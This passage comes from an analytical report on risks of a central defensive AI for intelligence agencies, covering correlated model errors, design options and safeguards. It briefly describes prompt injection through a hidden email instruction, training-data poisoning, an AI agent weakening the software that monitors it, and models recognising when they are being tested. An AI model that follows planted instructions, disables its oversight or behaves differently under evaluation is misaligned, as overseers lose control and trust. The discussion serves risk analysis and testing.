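| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six plus the five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Two independent judges that each err 8 percent of the time would both err in 0.64 percent of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, this rises to about 4.8 percent. Variety helps, but not always enough to make up for weaker members. On this test, a vote among the three most accurate models did better than a vote among the more varied group of eleven. On a second set of questions, about safety, the varied group scored 71.3 percent and the top three scored 68.0 percent.

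Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 problems, so no vote among the models could have produced the right answer to those. That is 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted, though with only 17 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

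Voting can also discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. Models that failed on a question usually chose the same wrong option. A system that reported only the majority view would have hidden many correct minority answers.

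Asking one model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either, because it averages out the model's random mistakes but not the ones it shares with other models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined models' rough numerical estimates and found correlations of about 0.65 between different models' average errors, using measures that limit the effect of extreme cases.

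These tests used exam questions, estimates and text comparisons, and none measured whether models overlook the same terrorist plots. Some shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that models from three companies provide three independent opinions.

### False connections and planted evidence

A model can also connect facts that have nothing to do with each other. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) warns that generative AI produces many "convincing-but-wrong" hypotheses and that analysts may give them too much weight because they sound authoritative. This could undo some of the benefit of automated follow-up. Older software would have given an analyst a long list of chance matches, most of them obviously silly, but a language model could attach a plausible story to each one.

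Checking one model's answers against another's may not expose such mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared an OpenAI model with several versions of Anthropic's Claude and found that the models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. The comparison covered only 46 questions, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

Enemies can also plant false evidence. The informant Curveball misled several agencies before the Iraq war, and a forged report in a shared database would reach every AI that uses it. Language models are also more prone than human readers to treat text in a document as an instruction. A plotter might hide a sentence in an email telling any AI that reads it to classify the sender as harmless. Designers can reduce this risk by separating the documents from the system's instructions, but they have not eliminated it.

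An enemy could interfere earlier, by corrupting the training data. Finch notes in the commentary *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network* that Congress has required the Defense Department to protect both its AI models and their training data. An advantage of centralization is that one model is easier to secure than fifty, but an attacker who defeats that model has defeated the whole defense.

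### Dependence and concentrated power

A central system can fail without any attack. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to relax limits on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration labeled the company's products a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to phase them out, a decision Anthropic challenged in court. An agency that had built its whole defense on those models would have had to replace them because of a contract dispute. Ellis said the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain its work and would use several suppliers.

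The system could also disable safeguards itself, for example if an AI agent took a routine instruction as permission to weaken the software that monitors it.

There are other dangers even if the system works perfectly. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (Torr, Morse and Trager, 2025) identifies four features of AI surveillance that strengthen authoritarian power: mass data collection, reasoning that outsiders cannot inspect, automated decisions, and the absence of human review. Any central defensive AI would probably have the first two, and giving it authority to act could add the other two.

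The 9/11 Commission worried about concentrated power even when the proposed center was an office staffed by people, and fusion centers have misused tools far weaker than a central AI. Many people still have to cooperate to carry out an unlawful order given to such offices. Analysts have to compile a list of people and police have to visit them, and any of them may refuse, delay or tell a reporter. If an AI system could do most of this work, a government would need fewer people's cooperation.

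Bostrom raises the same problem on a larger scale. He warns that a world government could become a single point of failure if a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, because the rulers might never allow experiments that could show a better way.

### How good are the replies?

Defenders of a central AI usually offer three safeguards: several different models, human review and limits on what the system may do.

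Using different models to check each other helps only to the extent that they make different errors. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, changing the style of the instructions did not reliably make errors more independent. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company. A better check would use different evidence. If one AI wrongly flags the van's buyer from sales records, a second that reads only the water company's repair schedule is less likely to repeat the mistake.

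Human review is a more convincing safeguard when reviewers have time and independent information. If an AI raised 1,000 alerts a day and each took half an hour to review, the work would occupy about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. At three minutes per alert, about six people could do it, but they would have time for little beyond reading the AI's explanation, which is the part of the alert most likely to sound convincing. Managers could test the review by planting false alerts and counting how many the reviewers reject.

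Limited authority is the strongest of the three replies, because it reduces the harm from mistakes nobody anticipated. The limits should depend on how easily someone can reverse the action. A system can quickly undo a mistaken ten-minute block on a suspicious internet address, but not a mistaken decision to send armed police to a house. But limits can loosen over time, as the CIA's expected move from "coworkers" to autonomous partners suggests. A limit set only by agency policy is easier to drop than one that Congress writes into law or engineers build into the system's access rights.

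### Four ways to build it

"Central defensive AI" could mean at least four different systems. The table lists what each would integrate and the earlier case most relevant to it.

| Design | What it integrates | Case that favors it | Case that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data layer | Data | Flight 253: analysts had to search many systems separately | Manning: wide access allowed a mass leak |
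| One AI analyst that only advises | Data and much of the judgment | HiddenBench: agents with all the facts did far better | Iraq, 2002: one shared assumption shaped the estimate |
| Several independent AI analysts on shared data | Data | Iraq, 2002: separate specialists doubted the tubes | Curveball: one false source misled several agencies |
| One AI with authority to act | Data, judgment and authority | January 2000: nobody took charge of following Mihdhar | Illinois, 2011: officials repeated a false alarm that one call would have settled |

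A shared data layer has the best evidence behind it and the least ambitious goal. But Chicago's police districts showed that people do not always use a useful tool, so an agency would also need to make someone responsible for checking the shared data.

An AI adviser would examine intelligence from across the agencies. Its main advantage would be in connecting clues that mean nothing separately, such as a repair crew's schedule and an arrival at the gate. If each agency reports only its own verdict, that connection is lost. The danger is that officials stop forming their own views. If the president sees only the AI's assessment, the system has centralized judgment, even though the law calls the assessment advice.

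In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, argued that very capable AI need not be one all-purpose agent. Developers could keep such a system limited by building many services, each with a bounded task, that check one another. A defensive system might use one service to match names, another to judge how reliable a source is and a third to look for innocent explanations, while officials decide what to do.

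AI has developed somewhat differently, with companies now training a few large general models and adapting them to many tasks. Three services that look separate to an official could therefore all run on the same model and share its blind spots. Drexler's design still limits what each service can see and do, but it produces independent checks only if the builders choose the underlying models with that in mind.

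Drexler's later essay *Security without Dystopia* applies a similar idea to surveillance. An AI searches rich data inside a secure boundary and may follow any clue, but it can report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators may ask only a limited number of questions about particular cases. Strong evidence unlocks more information, much as a subpoena does, and several officials may have to approve sensitive steps with separate digital keys.

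In the reservoir case, police would learn about the uniforms and the van but nothing about the other people whose records the AI had read. An office limited to 1,000 queries a week would need about 1,900 years to look up 100 million people. But that limit does not apply to the AI inside the boundary, which has already read everything, so whoever defines a "threat" has most of the power. If a president could add a political view to the definition, the AI would produce a list of opponents under the same safeguards. The definition needs at least as much protection as the data, such as a requirement that a court approve changes.

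Several independent AI analysts would give officials a better chance of seeing a mistake. David Cattler, a former NATO intelligence chief, told AFCEA he worried about how the alliance's 32 members would reconcile AI models that reached different conclusions from similar data. The measurements of shared errors suggest that the models may instead agree too readily. When they do disagree, someone still has to decide which view to act on, and a summary should include the reasons for the minority view because a lone dissenting model is sometimes right.

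Giving one AI authority to act has the weakest support. The clash between the FBI and the New York police over Zazi shows why a single person or office should direct each case, but not why software should direct every case in the country. Cyberdefense is the most plausible exception, because attacks can spread faster than people can respond and many countermeasures can be undone. Even there, each network could run its own defensive AI and share warnings with the others.

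Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to go further in that direction. He wants inventors to focus on protections that work without a central authority deciding who is dangerous, such as more secure software or cleaner indoor air to slow a pandemic. At the reservoir, a sensor that closes a valve when the water changes would protect the city from a plot that every analyst had missed.

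Bostrom agrees that developing defensive technology first can help, but says it cannot solve cases in which destruction has a lasting advantage over defense. Which approach is better depends largely on how common such cases will be, which nobody knows. For threats that have good defenses, Buterin's approach avoids both the false alarms and the concentration of power.

### Where agencies are a poor analogy for AI

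Most of the evidence on integration comes from organizations of people, and software differs from them in ways that cut in both directions.

Agencies restrict who may read secret files partly because an officer can't forget what they have read. A program can compare two files, report that they do not match and delete its working copy. If outsiders can verify the deletion, there is less reason to apply need-to-know rules to a machine search than to a human one. A program also has no career to protect, but the staff of the agency that owns it still do, so an agency that refuses to share with a rival's analysts may also refuse to share with the rival's AI.

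Separate agencies have usually had different staff and habits, which gave some protection against shared mistakes. That protection could disappear without any reorganization if the CIA, the FBI and fifty state police forces each buy the same model. They may all start to make the same errors, which is the main drawback of integrated judgment, without the benefit of integrated data, because their files would remain as divided as before.

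A faulty update to a central model could change every assessment in the country overnight, whereas a badly trained analyst misjudges only her own cases. But engineers could reverse the update the next day, while retraining thousands of people takes years.

Researchers can test an AI much more thoroughly than an agency, and this is the most useful difference between them. Nobody can rerun the CIA's work from January 2000 to see whether it would do better. But a government could plant records of an invented plot among millions of real ones, have a central AI and several separate ones search them, and repeat the test a thousand times with different clues missing or forged. It could then count the missed plots and false alarms for each design.

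Rosen and Covino note that models increasingly show signs of recognizing when they are being evaluated, so a good result on such tests might not predict what the system does with a real plot. Testers would have to make the invented cases hard to tell from ordinary work and keep planting them after the system goes into use.
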